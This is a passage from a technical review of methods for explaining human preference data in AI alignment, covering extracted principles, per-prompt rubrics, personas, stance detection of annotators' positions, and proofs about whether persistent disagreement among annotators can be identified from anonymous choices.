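The later steps only select among the proposed rules, so poor proposals limit the final result. Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, found that many proposals were too narrow, such as one about the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. They asked for more general rules, picked the rule nearest the center of each cluster instead of a random one, and in a second version showed the model three similar pairs at once. Agreement rose from 71 to 76 percent on UltraFeedback pairs with clear differences in rating, but stayed just under 61 percent on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF.

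Movva and colleagues compared Inverse Constitutional AI with their sparse features on five datasets, taking the top ten features from each method on each dataset. They entered each method's features in a regression that controlled for length and counted how many were statistically significant predictors of the choices. Of the 50 features from each method, 43 were significant for the sparse method and 28 for Inverse Constitutional AI. When both sets were in one regression, the counts fell to 34 for the sparse method and 21 for Inverse Constitutional AI.

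The principles tended to be broad, such as answering the question directly with specifics. They did not capture the preference for Markdown formatting on LMArena or the dislike of luxury recommendations in Community Alignment. But on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, eight of the ten principles remained significant in the joint regression, compared with four sparse features. Movva and colleagues conclude that the methods can complement each other.

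Counting significant features favors methods that find many separate predictors, and it doesn't show which method comes closer to people's reasons. A significant result is also stronger evidence for the wording of a principle than for the written description of a sparse feature. A language model scored the pairs on each principle by reading it, while the autoencoder scored them on sparse features without using the descriptions.

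### A rubric for each prompt

A single short list of principles has to cover medical questions, poems and travel plans. Rubric learning instead trains a model to write new criteria for each prompt. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to long research reports written by AI systems. Sixteen experts compared pairs of reports. At least three of them judged each pair, and the majority choice became the label.

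The generator sees only the user's request and writes between 7 and 20 criteria, each with a weight w. A judge model then rates how well a report meets each criterion, and the ratings v, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, are averaged:

S = (w₁v₁ + … + w_Kv_K) / (w₁ + … + w_K)

The rubric earns +1 if the report the experts chose has the higher score and −1 otherwise. Reinforcement learning then trains the generator on these rewards.

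For the question about ibuprofen, a rubric might give a weight of 5 to warning about blood pressure and 2 to brevity. If the short answer is rated 0.9 and 1.0 on these criteria and the long answer 0.9 and 0.3, the short answer scores (4.5 + 2)/7 = 0.93 and the long one (4.5 + 0.6)/7 = 0.73. The rubric gets its +1 for ranking the short answer first. It would get the same +1 if the annotator had rejected the long answer for its false claim about food, which the rubric doesn't cover.

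Lv and colleagues added a second reward, a language model's rating of the rubric's quality from 0 to 4, and a penalty for bad formatting. With the equal weights they used, a rubric that ranks the reports wrongly but scores 3.5 for quality gets 2.5 in total, while one that ranks them correctly but scores 1 for quality gets only 2. The model's rating can therefore outweigh the experts' choice. The table shows accuracy on held-out comparisons. Wherever a model was needed to pick the report or write the rubric, it was Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

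| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One general rubric written by people | 48.8 |
| Model picks the better report without a rubric | 54.5 |
| Untrained model writes the rubric | 58.5 |
| Generator imitates rubrics by GPT-5 | 59.6 |
| Generator rewarded for apparent quality only | 61.5 |
| Generator rewarded for matching the experts only | 64.8 |
| Generator rewarded for both | 65.7 |

The generator rewarded only for apparent quality never learned from an expert's choice, yet it beat chance by 11.5 points, compared with 15.7 for the best version. The experts' choices account for the difference of about four points. That difference matters to a developer, because research systems trained on the resulting rubrics did considerably better on a public benchmark than systems trained on rubrics by GPT-5, but it is weak evidence that the criteria are the experts' own.

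Two experts agreed on 71.4 percent of pairs, which Lv and colleagues treat as a practical upper limit on the accuracy of any such model. The limit may be higher, because the model has to predict the majority choice of three experts, not one expert's choice. If all the disagreement comes from pairs where experts are equally likely to choose either report, the best possible accuracy is about 71 percent. But if every expert has an 83 percent chance of choosing the better report in every pair, two experts still agree about 71 percent of the time, and a perfect model would match the majority in about 92 percent of pairs.

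The experts also wrote one to three sentences giving the dominant reason for each choice. Lv and colleagues kept these explanations for auditing and quality control and didn't use them in training, so the explanations could serve as an independent check on the generated criteria. However, the instructions had told the experts to weigh four qualities, and to put alignment with the request first when the qualities conflicted, so a match might only show that both the rubric and the expert reflected the instructions.

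Other recent systems use variations of this scheme. *OpenRubrics* (2025) trains one model to write the rubric and another, the judge, to predict the choice from it. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) rewards both models when the prediction is correct, so they can learn any criteria that lead the judge to the recorded choice. *CDRRM* (2026) argues that earlier methods produce coarse, overlapping criteria.

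*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) writes five candidate rubrics for each labelled pair and checks whether each rubric supports the recorded choice. This check is a weak filter if a rubric unrelated to the choice has a 50 percent chance of supporting it, because at least one of five such rubrics would then pass 97 percent of the time.

*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on emotionally supportive dialogue, notes that a rubric's weights can rank the preferred response higher without reflecting the support it gives. It therefore adds a reward for ordering the weights by how often each kind of support appears in the preferred response. This ties the rubric more closely to the text, but an annotator may choose a reply with a lot of reassurance because of its one piece of practical advice.

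### A persona from a few choices

A rubric that depends only on the prompt is the same for every annotator. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) instead introduces a method that writes a description of one person, called a persona. A language model sees pairs of responses the person has judged, but not which one they chose. For each pair, it explains which response the person might prefer and predicts their choice. The program discards explanations that led to wrong predictions. It repeats this process ten times on random subsets of the pairs and keeps the set of explanations that best helps the model predict some of the person's other choices. The model then condenses these explanations into the persona, and the program selects some of the person's past choices to show with it as examples.

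Ryan and colleagues tested this on users of PRISM and Chatbot Arena, as LMArena was then called. They kept only pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed strongly, which removes many of the pairs that a model could get right just from what people generally prefer. The table shows the percent accuracy of Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The margins of error are about 4 percentage points for Chatbot Arena and 1.2 for PRISM.

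| What the model is given | Arena, 8B | Arena, 70B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 53.7 | 56.7 | 52.8 | 54.4 |
| Persona | 57.4 | 53.7 | 53.7 | 53.8 |
| Example choices | 55.1 | 62.0 | 54.9 | 57.8 |
| Persona and examples | 57.9 | 62.0 | 53.3 | 57.0 |

The smaller model did better when it wrote personas using instructions optimized on the larger one, reaching 61.6 percent on Arena and 55.2 percent on PRISM. Ryan and colleagues report a gain of up to 4.4 points on Arena over a model that kept running notes on the user. With the larger model, the gain came from the examples, and the persona added nothing. This matters for attributing reasons because the persona is the part that reads like an explanation of the person's choices. An ordinary reward model trained on everyone's choices did better than any of these, with 71.5 percent on Arena and 63.5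 percent on PRISM, and adding personas changed its accuracy by less than the margin of error.

A more direct test compared the personas with the sentence or two that PRISM participants had written about what they most wanted from a chatbot. GPT-4o mini judged that 56 percent of the larger model's personas matched what the same person had written. When the researchers paired personas with random participants, 46 to 47 percent still matched. The personas contain some information about individuals, but many are general enough to fit other people too.

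### Separating the principles from the model's taste

When a model is told to follow a list of principles, its verdicts still depend partly on how it would judge without the list. If it already agrees with annotators on 73 percent of pairs, it will also score 73 percent with a list of platitudes that doesn't change its verdicts. Several controls can show how much the list contributes. The table compares agreement using extracted principles with agreement in the control. The HH-RLHF figures are from Henneking and Beger, and the others are from Findeis and colleagues.

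| Control | Choices | Extracted principles | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| No principles | AlpacaEval | 68.5 | 72.6 |
| Principles written without seeing any choices | AlpacaEval | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Unrelated principles, such as preferring cats | HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 60.8 | 56.6 |
| The other group's principles | PRISM, group A | 77.2 | 50.0 |
| No principles, model's verdicts reversed | AlpacaEval, choices reversed | 66.4 | 72.3 |

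The most damaging result is in the second row, where GPT-4o invented principles for each pair without seeing the annotators' choices, and matched those choices as well as it did with principles extracted from them. On HH-RLHF, where unrelated principles should leave a model guessing at random, it still beat chance by more than 6 points. Henneking and Beger suggest that a similar result on synthetic data arose because models find it hard to pick a harmful response, whatever principles they are given.

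GPT-4o's own preferences usually disagree with the reversed choices, so the rise in agreement from 27 to 66 percent on AlpacaEval shows that the lists changed its verdicts. It doesn't show that the lists conveyed anything specific. A list that amounted to "pick the worse response" would do at least as well, since inverting GPT-4o's own verdicts gives 72 percent. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few contrary principles may be enough to bring out an "opposite persona". GPT-3.5 Turbo reached only 39 percent with the same lists.

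Researchers can test for overfitting by randomly marking one response in each pair as the preferred one, running all five steps again, and measuring how well the new principles reproduce the random choices. Agreement well above 50 percent on the pairs used to write the principles would come from tailoring them to those pairs. Findeis and colleagues report no such test. It would be most useful for the two Arena users, whose principles were written and tested on the same dozen or so choices.

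Another control reverses a principle while keeping the choices the same. If a model applies "choose the longer answer", replacing "longer" with "shorter" should lower agreement from 57 percent to 43 percent. Findeis and colleagues didn't run this as a separate experiment, but a larger study of theirs, covering about 13,000 choices, includes two nearly opposite principles. On Arena data, preferring the response that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57.1 percent of the choices to which it applied, and preferring the "more concise and structured" one matched 42.9 percent. The figures for PRISM were 57.7 and 42.7 percent. The model evidently applied both principles consistently, at least for a trait as visible as length.

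Principles about less visible traits are more open to interpretation. Clifford and colleagues found that when two different models considered the same principle applicable, the models agreed on which response it favored 73 percent of the time. Agreement within a single model was only about 81 percent. Different models may therefore apply somewhat different criteria for a principle such as "choose the more helpful answer", and an annotator may apply yet another.

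Even a list that passes every control may not be the only one that explains the choices. Clifford and colleagues found that different ways of discovering principles can produce lists with quite different content that reproduce the choices equally well, which is a general problem in choosing between explanations. Checking a list against known principles is also difficult. Henneking and Beger asked a language model to rate from 1 to 10 how closely extracted principles matched the five they had planted, and it gave the planted list only 5.8 when comparing it with itself. Findeis and colleagues write that their constitutions "cannot claim to reconstruct an individual's true reasoning process", and their software displays a warning about misinterpretation every time it generates one.

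## Reasons as stances on a question

A principle such as "choose the more concise answer" can apply to almost any prompt. When a prompt is about abortion or taxes, an annotator may have a more specific reason for choosing a response, namely that it took her side. A stance is a position for, against or neutral towards a stated claim or target, and stance detection is the task of recognizing one in a text. Stance detection could help show whether annotators choose responses they agree with, but it needs text the annotator wrote, and a choice between two chatbot responses doesn't include any.

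### Stance and sentiment

*Stance Detection* (Burnham, 2023) defines stance as "how an individual would answer a proposition" and sentiment as positive or negative emotion. The two can differ. "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!" is a cheerful sentence by someone who opposes Trump. "I'm sick of these idiots blocking the new bike lanes" is angry, but its writer wants the bike lanes. "I'm voting for Joe Biden" takes a side without emotional words, and could come from an enthusiast or someone who considers Biden the least bad option. Sentiment analysis, which measures only emotion, would get the first two writers' positions wrong and miss the third's.

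A stance detector takes a target and a text and returns "favor", "against" or "neutral". In Burnham's definition, a text expresses support for a claim if a human reader who knows the context would infer that support from it. This excludes guessing people's views from what they write about other subjects, such as when a model infers that someone opposes gun control because she posts about country music. That inference relies on a correlation in the population.

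Researchers can apply a detector to preference data in two ways. They can classify the two responses in each comparison and record which side the annotator picks over many comparisons, which shows the positions she selects. Or they can classify the annotator's own words, in the prompts she typed or the explanations she wrote, which shows the positions she seems to hold. Neither method establishes that her position decided a particular choice.

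### How accurately models detect stance

*Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested recent language models on 3,006 English texts and 2,584 turns from Chinese online conversations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 matched the human label for 78.5 percent of the English texts and 74.7 percent of the Chinese turns. The researchers had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so these figures may understate what the models can do.

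GPT-5.6 rarely confused "favor" with "against". Only 35 of its 655 errors on the Chinese data were of this kind, and the rest involved "neutral". Jev, a model specialized for choosing among fixed options, did about as well as GPT-5.6 on the English texts but confused "favor" with "against" 373 times on the Chinese ones. All the models did worse when the target was a full claim instead of a noun phrase, perhaps because claims can contain negations and conditions.

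Human labels are themselves uncertain. *Multi-Perspective Stance Detection* (Muscato, Bushipaka and colleagues, 2024) used news documents on controversial topics, each labelled by three crowdworkers. Agreement between the workers was only 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The "neutral" label also combines different kinds of text. In Li and colleagues' instructions, it covers texts that are unrelated to the target, only report information, or are too ambiguous to classify. A refusal to discuss abortion, a careful summary of both sides, and an answer about something else could all be "neutral", though an annotator might react to each very differently.

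### Classifying the responses

Chatbots often take no side on political questions. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) examined how six models wrote about 107 issues in the Swedish election. On 77 of them, most of GPT's responses were neutral or ambivalent. An annotator comparing two responses from such a model will often have no side to choose. Prompting the model to take a particular side solves most of this problem. For at least 97 percent of the propositions, half or more of the responses took the requested side.

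Even responses written to take a side can be hard to classify. In *Through the LLM Looking Glass* (2025), ten people read 500 articles that language models had written from assigned ideological perspectives, with words such as "socialism" blanked out. The readers' majority label matched the assigned perspective 75 percent of the time. Some mismatches may have occurred because the models did not write as instructed.

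Suppose a classifier identifies the side of a response correctly 75 percent of the time and otherwise reports the opposite side. When the two responses in a pair take opposite sides, it gets both right 56 percent of the time and both wrong 6 percent of the time. In the remaining 38 percent, it puts both responses on the same side, so the pair drops out of the analysis. An annotator who always picks her own side would then appear to do so in 90 percent of the remaining pairs. These errors remove more pairs than they reverse, provided that the classifier is equally accurate on both sides.

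### An annotator who picks the defense of a policy

A harder problem remains even if every label is correct. Suppose a user asks whether a city should charge drivers to enter its center. Response A defends the charge in clear, well-organized paragraphs. Response B declines to discuss political questions. The annotator picks A, and a stance detector labels A "favor" and B "neutral".

She may agree with the charge. Or she may have no view on it and have picked A for its writing, or because she dislikes being refused an answer. Other pairs on the same question could help separate these explanations. The table shows what she would tend to choose if only one were true.

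| New pair | She agrees with the charge | She likes good writing | She dislikes refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense or attack, equally well written | Defense | Either | Either |
| Clumsy defense or polished attack | Defense | Attack | Either |
| Polished attack or refusal | Probably the refusal | Attack | Attack |

Researchers who want to measure agreement should therefore use pairs like those in the first row, which argue for opposite sides and are similar in quality. If the annotator consistently picks the defense in such pairs, agreement is the more likely explanation. She might agree because she values clean air or because she believes the charge reduces traffic.

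### How a response expresses an opinion

Annotators comparing political responses can care more about how a response handles opinions than which side it takes. Movva and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find features of the responses in PRISM. Asserting definite opinions lowers a response's predicted win rate by 8 percentage points, and declining to express any personal opinion on controversial topics lowers it by 14. At equal length, a response with definite opinions would win about 46 percent of comparisons against one without them, and a response that declines to give an opinion would win about 43 percent against one that doesn't decline. Movva and colleagues conclude that annotators want the model to respond, but with the right amount of balance.

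The evidence that annotators like balance is less direct. It comes from features such as a neutral, formal tone and neutral discussion of religion, each of which raises the win rate by 9 points. The feature that describes balance most directly, whether a response leaves out one side's arguments, has almost no effect. The feature descriptions are also too imprecise to support fine distinctions. For example, a "neutral, impersonal tone" that avoids first-person opinions raises the win rate by 5 points, while avoiding personal opinions in a "neutral, informational tone" lowers it by 8.

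These averages also do not show that which side an opinion takes is unimportant. If annotators picked a definite opinion 60 percent of the time when they agreed with it and 32 percent when they disagreed, and the two cases were equally common, the average would be the same 46 percent. To check this, researchers would need to know each participant's position on the issue. PRISM does not record this, as Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*.

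Stray and colleagues collected this information by asking 7,434 Americans for their positions on controversial issues such as abortion and gun control. They then showed the participants responses without revealing which model had written them or how it had been prompted. Some responses argued for one side, and others gave each side a short paragraph. On average, balanced responses lost less than 10 percent in approval compared with responses that argued for the participant's own side, and the two sides' approval of the balanced responses differed by less than 5 percent.

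These people evidently approved of responses for reasons other than agreement. But they rated only one response per issue, and small differences in ratings can become large differences in choices. Suppose a third of people would rate the agreeing response one step higher on the five-point scale and everyone else would rate the two equally. Average approval would differ by only about 8 points out of 100. But if the people who rated the two equally chose at random, the agreeing response would be chosen in two thirds of direct comparisons.

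Each response therefore needs two labels, one for its stance and one for how it handles the question. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) offers one scheme for the second label, which separates refusing, avoiding the question, presenting several reasonable views, taking a side openly, and taking a side without acknowledging it. With both labels, researchers could test whether an annotator who rejects a response objects to its position or to its evasiveness.

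### Reading the annotator's own words

An annotator's prompts and explanations reflect her views more directly than any response does, but they may contain little about the issue. *PRISM-X* (2026) quotes a retired man in PRISM who wrote that people are "stronger when in unity" and should work together. A detector could label him as favoring teamwork, but his statement gives no position on abortion. A prompt can also be misleading, because someone who asks a chatbot to defend a policy may support it, or may want to test the chatbot or hear the other side.

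Models can also miss stances. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) had three open models label tweets about abortion. Human labellers had marked 67.5 percent of the tweets as opposing abortion, but with an ordinary prompt the models marked only 28 to 44 percent that way, and labelled too many as having no stance. If a model did the same to annotators' explanations, people with firm views would appear to have none, and researchers might wrongly conclude that the annotators' choices had nothing to do with the issue.

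The best-documented comparison between what people write and what they report about themselves predates today's chatbots. *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (Joseph, Shugars and colleagues, 2021) draws on a large American survey whose respondents could volunteer their Twitter handles. The team selected 1,372 tweets by 1,129 people about Donald Trump, lockdowns, face masks or COVID-19 vaccines. Two researchers judged each person's stance from the tweet without seeing the survey answers, and a third resolved disagreements. The team excluded tweets from the survey comparison if either of the first two researchers had no confidence in the label.

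The readers almost never identified people who had given neutral answers in the survey. Among people who had taken a side, over 90 percent of those the readers judged pro-Trump or against masks, vaccines or lockdowns had given matching survey answers. But about 30 percent of those they judged pro-vaccine or pro-mask had given the opposite answer, as had about 25 percent of those they judged anti-Trump.

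The 30 percent figure depends partly on how the researchers chose the tweets. They sampled similar numbers of supporters, opponents and neutral people, although the survey had about three vaccine supporters for every opponent. If the sample had matched the survey's mix and the rates of misjudgment had stayed the same, only about 12 percent of those judged pro-vaccine would have been opponents. The failure to recognize neutral people does not depend on the mix in this way.

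Some of the mismatch came from timing. Many people answered the vaccine questions before vaccines were available and tweeted when they got their shots, by which time some had changed their minds. But two survey answers by the same person agreed more often than a tweet and a survey answer did, even when equally far apart in time, so changes of mind cannot explain all of the mismatch. People may also express different views in public than in a survey. Other tweets were about a related matter, such as how exhausted parents were by homeschooling during lockdowns, which many of those parents supported. Similarly, an annotator who complains that a response about lockdowns "ignores how hard it was on parents" could still support lockdowns.

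*Rethinking stance detection* (2025) argues that a stance belongs to a person, not a message, and that researchers mostly study messages because they lack people's own reports of their stances. Later research has checked models against self-reports, but for party rather than individual issues. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026), Lee, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o guess whether 3,511 users of a debating site were Democrats or Republicans. On a measure where random guessing scores 0.5, it scored 0.65 from single arguments and 0.75 when it combined a person's political arguments. In *Artificially intelligent opinion polling* (2026), Cerina and Duch instead compare a model's labels for social media users with those of human raters, and report that the two tend to agree. This agreement is weaker evidence about the users, since the raters can misread them too.

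### What the labeller sees

The stance a reader perceives also depends on what else the reader knows. In *ConStance*, Joseph, Friedland and colleagues (2017) had crowdworkers judge whether the person who wrote each of 562 tweets supported Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump. Workers saw each tweet alone or with one of five additions: part of the author's profile, the full profile, two earlier tweets, two earlier political tweets, or the author's party registration. At least three workers labelled each tweet in each condition. Workers who saw the same information usually agreed, but the majority label was the same in all six conditions for only 43 percent of the tweets.

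The researchers then built a model, also called ConStance, that treats the author's true stance as a latent variable. Two sources of error separate it from the recorded label. The context c may make a true stance y look like s, and annotator a may then record s as r:

P(r | y) = Σₛ P(s | y, context c) × P(r | s, annotator a)

The model estimated that a Trump supporter's tweet, shown alone, looked pro-Trump about 65 percent of the time and neutral about 35 percent. If a worker records what she sees 90 percent of the time and each of the other two labels 5 percent of the time, she would label the tweet's author a Trump supporter with probability 0.65 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.05, or about 0.60.

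Too little context thus made workers choose "neutral" too often, but knowing the party of a tweet's author led them to see support for a candidate where the tweet expressed none. A classifier trained with ConStance reached an F1 score of 0.77, versus 0.71 for the best classifier trained on majority labels. The researchers labeled the test tweets themselves after studying each author's account, so the higher score shows better agreement with well-informed readers. It doesn't show whether the classifier agrees better with what the tweets' authors would have answered.

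Burnham's later work supports the point about missing context. Human coders disagreed on 34 percent of texts that did not name Trump, compared with 19.5 percent of those that did. But Nguyen and Kim (2025), in *Is External Information Useful for Stance Detection with LLMs?*, found that adding material from Wikipedia or web searches usually made language models worse at the task, by as much as 27.9 percent, because the models tended to adopt the stance of the added material. Fine-tuning reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

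Inferring an annotator's stance from preference data risks circular reasoning. If a model reads her prompt together with the response she chose, it may attribute the response's stance to her. Her stance would then seem to explain her choice when the model had inferred it from that choice. To avoid this, researchers can have the model label her stance from her own words before it sees either response. Some explanations, such as "A is right about the costs", make little sense without the responses. For these, the model could see both responses in random order without being told which one she chose.

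## Whether types and lasting disagreement can be identified

The methods described so far always return a vector, a type, a list of principles or a stance, but they do not show whether a different answer would have fitted the choices equally well. A quantity is identifiable if, under stated assumptions, unlimited data of a given kind would fix its value uniquely. More data of the same kind helps when comparisons are scarce, but it cannot determine the value of a quantity that is not identifiable.

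The rotated axes of a low-rank model were one example of failed identification, but every rotation predicted the same choices for each person. Other failures matter more because the rival explanations describe different kinds of people and call for different responses from a developer.

### Three populations behind an even split

Suppose 1,000 people each compare the short and long answers about ibuprofen once, and 500 choose each. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) describes three populations that would produce this result. In the first, everyone's preference varies by chance, and each person is equally likely to favor either answer whenever asked. In the second, half the people always prefer the short answer and half always prefer the long one. In the third, nobody has a preference, but the form has no option for saying so, and everyone picks at random.

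A developer could treat disagreement in the first population as noise and average it out. For the second, the developer might train the chatbot to give different people different answers. For the third, the developer should probably ask annotators a better question.

Three quantities distinguish these populations. Count a preference for the short answer as +1, a preference for the long one as −1 and no preference as 0. An annotator's lean is the average she would give if someone could ask her afresh many times. Then:

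- the average preference μ is the mean lean across annotators;
- the persistent disagreement τ is the variance of the leans across annotators;
- the share with no preference α is the average probability that an annotator has no preference.

| | Alike, answering at random | Two firm camps | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average preference μ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Persistent disagreement τ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
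| Share with no preference α | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two different people disagree | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One person asked twice disagrees with herself | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| People choose "no preference" if they can | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Ordinary preference data without annotator identities reveal only the fourth row, which is the same for all three.

### What anonymous choices leave open

If people with no preference pick at random, the probability that an annotator chooses the short answer is (1 + μ)/2. A 70 percent share for the short answer therefore means that μ is 0.4. Saravanan and colleagues prove that anonymous forced choices fix μ and leave the other two quantities free to take any values that satisfy

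α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

If μ is 0.4, the share with no preference could be from 0 to 0.6. If that share is 0, persistent disagreement could be from 0 to 0.84. All three can be determined only if the result is unanimous.

The first half of the proof shows that no population can fall outside these limits. Someone who has no preference 30 percent of the time can't lean further than 0.7 in either direction, so the more often people have no preference, the smaller their average preference and the lasting differences between them can be.

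The second half shows that every combination inside the limits can occur, by constructing a population for each. Suppose μ = 0.4 and α = 0.2. In one population, everyone is alike and prefers the short answer 60 percent of the time, the long one 20 percent of the time and neither the remaining 20 percent, so τ is 0. In another, 60 percent of people always prefer the short answer, 20 percent always prefer the long one and 20 percent never have a preference, which gives the largest possible τ, 0.64. Drawing half the annotators from each population gives 0.32, and other proportions give every other value between 0 and 0.64. In all of these mixtures, 70 percent of people choose the short answer.

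A better algorithm therefore cannot help, because any procedure that uses only anonymous choices gets the same data from two such populations and must treat them the same way. If the right response differs between them, the procedure will be wrong at least half the time for at least one. Saravanan and colleagues illustrate this with simulated comparisons that called for averaging, personalizing or asking again. A rule based on anonymous choices did about as well as guessing, and only a rule that used both extra kinds of data described below reliably distinguished the three cases.

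### Asking the same person twice

Repeated questions separate lasting differences from chance variation. Two different annotators disagree with probability (1 − μ²)/2. One annotator who answers the same question twice disagrees with herself with probability (1 − μ² − τ)/2, if her two answers are independent draws from the same lean. Subtracting one from the other gives

τ = 2 × (rate at which different people disagree − rate at which one person disagrees with herself)

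If two different people disagree 50 percent of the time and each person contradicts their own earlier answer 30 percent of the time, persistent disagreement is 2 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.4. Estimating this doesn't require an enormous study, since 100 people answering one evenly split comparison twice would give a standard error of about 0.09.

A value of 0.4 does not show whether people fall into camps, or what those camps look like. The population could consist of two equal groups, one choosing the short answer 82 percent of the time and the other 18 percent. Or 20 percent of people could always choose the short answer, 20 percent could always choose the long one, and the other 60 percent could answer at random. Both populations give rates of 50 and 30 percent. A third answer from each person would not distinguish them. A fourth would, but only barely, because 44.5 percent of people would give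 the same answer all four times in the first population and 47.5 percent in the second.

Nor does asking twice separate people who answer at random from people who have no preference. Both disagree with themselves half the time.

### When people remember what they said

The formula depends on repeated answers being independent once the annotator's lean is fixed. Saravanan and colleagues state this assumption but do not test it, because all their data are simulated. Real annotators may remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent or to avoid rereading 310 words.

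Memory alone could produce the result in the example. Suppose everyone answers at random the first time, so true persistent disagreement is zero. The second time, 40 percent of people remember and repeat their answer, and the other 60 percent answer at random again. People then disagree with themselves 0.6 × 50, or 30 percent, of the time, and the formula gives 0.4 instead of zero. A developer would mistake the effect of memory for lasting differences between annotators. In general, if a fraction r of annotators repeat their answers from memory, the formula overstates τ by 2r times the rate at which people would otherwise disagree with themselves.

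Other departures from independence have the same effect. Mood and tiredness affect both answers an annotator gives in one session, and the formula would count that influence as lasting even if it is gone the next day. The opposite error is possible if an annotator reads about drug interactions after the first session and switches sides for good before the second, because her switch would look like chance variation.

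Researchers can check the assumption that a person's repeated answers are independent by varying the delay between them. If the assumption holds, people should disagree with themselves as often after ten minutes as after a month. Suppose they do so 30 percent of the time after ten minutes and 45 percent after a month, while different people disagree with each other 50 percent of the time at both delays. The estimate of τ would fall from 0.4 to 0.1. The drop would show that the assumption fails, but not whether people had forgotten their first answers or changed their minds. Swapping the order of the responses and mixing the repeats in with many new pairs would make the first answer harder to remember. Swapping would also keep a habit of clicking left from looking like a firm preference.

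### Allowing "no preference"

With a "no preference" button, a developer can measure α as the share of people who press it, and μ as the share who choose the short answer minus the share who choose the long one. τ remains unknown, because one answer from each person can't show whether she would give it again. To learn all three, the developer also needs to repeat questions.

The button also removes the need for an assumption that favors ordinary data. Saravanan and colleagues assumed that people without a preference pick each response equally often. If half of all annotators have no preference and 80 percent of those pick the longer response, the longer response will win 65 percent of the choices even when the people with a preference are evenly divided. In that case, forced choices do not identify even the average preference. Randomizing the order of the responses cancels out a bias towards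 the left of the screen, but not a habit of picking the longer text.

Annotators may press the button for different reasons. One may find the two answers equally good, another may be unable to weigh caution against thoroughness, and a third may not feel qualified to judge medical advice. Counting these cases separately would require separate buttons. The calculation assumes that adding a button changes nothing else, but a tired annotator with a slight preference might press it to get to the next pair, which would inflate α.

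### What lasting disagreement can be about

Even a sound estimate of persistent disagreement does not show that annotators hold different values. Saravanan and colleagues note that different rubrics or readings of the task can also produce stable differences. If one person takes "helpful" to mean complete and another takes it to mean safe, they may disagree about the ibuprofen answers every time, but a clearer instruction could end the disagreement.

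Saravanan and colleagues cite *Diverging Preferences* (2024), in which Michael Zhang and colleagues sorted the causes of disagreement in preference datasets. Disagreement often came from underspecified tasks, response style and refusals to answer, not just from annotators' mistakes. An underspecified prompt could produce lasting disagreement if each annotator consistently fills the gap in their own way, or chance variation if each annotator fills it differently each time. Showing that a disagreement lasts therefore requires separate evidence from showing what caused it.

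### Average scores and their spread

The results so far concern how often people choose a response, but developers usually also want to know how strongly people prefer it. Shirali and colleagues prove that without information about annotators, no method can be guaranteed to rank responses by their average score across types of user. This holds for any model in which the probability of a choice changes continuously with the difference in scores, including Bradley-Terry.

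Populations with different preferences can produce the same win rate in anonymous comparisons. In one population, everyone scores the short answer 0.104 higher than the long one. In another, 70 percent of people score it 1 higher and 30 percent score it 3 lower, so on average it scores 0.2 lower. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the short answer wins 52.6 percent of anonymous comparisons in both populations, even though it has the higher average score only in the first.

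One possible remedy is to estimate how much the score difference varies between people and correct for it. Shirali and colleagues show that anonymous data rule this out as well, at least for methods that choose an estimate by minimizing an average penalty over the data, as most training does. But it is enough to know, for each choice, one other choice by the same person. They train a model to predict how likely a single person is to make two given choices. Let J₁ be the predicted probability that she would choose the short answer both times if she made the same comparison twice, and J₂ the probability that she would choose the short answer and then the long one. The estimated variance of the score difference is

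V = (J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)²) / (slope of the logistic curve at the average score difference)²

The numerator is the variance across people in the probability of choosing the short answer. When everyone has a preference, this variance equals a quarter of τ, so the two papers use the same information. The denominator converts the variance from the probability scale to the score scale.

The training data can consist of linked choices about different responses, so nobody has to answer the same question twice and memory is less of a problem. But the method relies on the model to predict correctly how a person would answer a repeated comparison, even though the training data may contain no repeated comparisons. The conversion into scores is also approximate. For the population with the 70-30 split, the formula gives a variance of 1.6, but the true value is 3.4.

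### Recovering two types from anonymous choices

Mixture models seem to offer a way around these results, since they can estimate each type's scores even when the data do not record who made which choice. These estimates rely on the assumed shape of the Bradley-Terry curve.

Average choice rates are not always enough to identify types. If two equally common types give length weights of +1 and −1, their probabilities of choosing the longer response add up to 1 for any pair, so the average is always 50 percent. Weights of +3 and −3 also give 50 percent for every pair, as does a single type that ignores length. According to Fang and colleagues, Zhao and Xia proved in 2019, with an explicit example, that mixtures of Bradley-Terry models are not identifiable.

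Fang and colleagues distinguish two standards. A model is strictly identifiable if the data determine every possible set of parameters, apart from the arbitrary numbering of the types. It is generically identifiable if there are exceptions, but parameters drawn at random from a continuous range have zero probability of being one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, prove that a mixture of two Bradley-Terry types is generically identifiable if there are at least five items and people compare every pair of them. This holds even if the comparisons are anonymous and the sizes of the two types are unknown.

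Four items would be too few because there would be more unknowns than choice rates. With n items, each of the two types has n − 1 free scores, since only differences between scores matter. The size of the first type is also unknown, which brings the total to 2n − 1. The data contain one choice rate for each pair of items, or n(n − 1)/2 in all. Four items therefore give six rates for seven unknowns, while five items give ten rates for nine.

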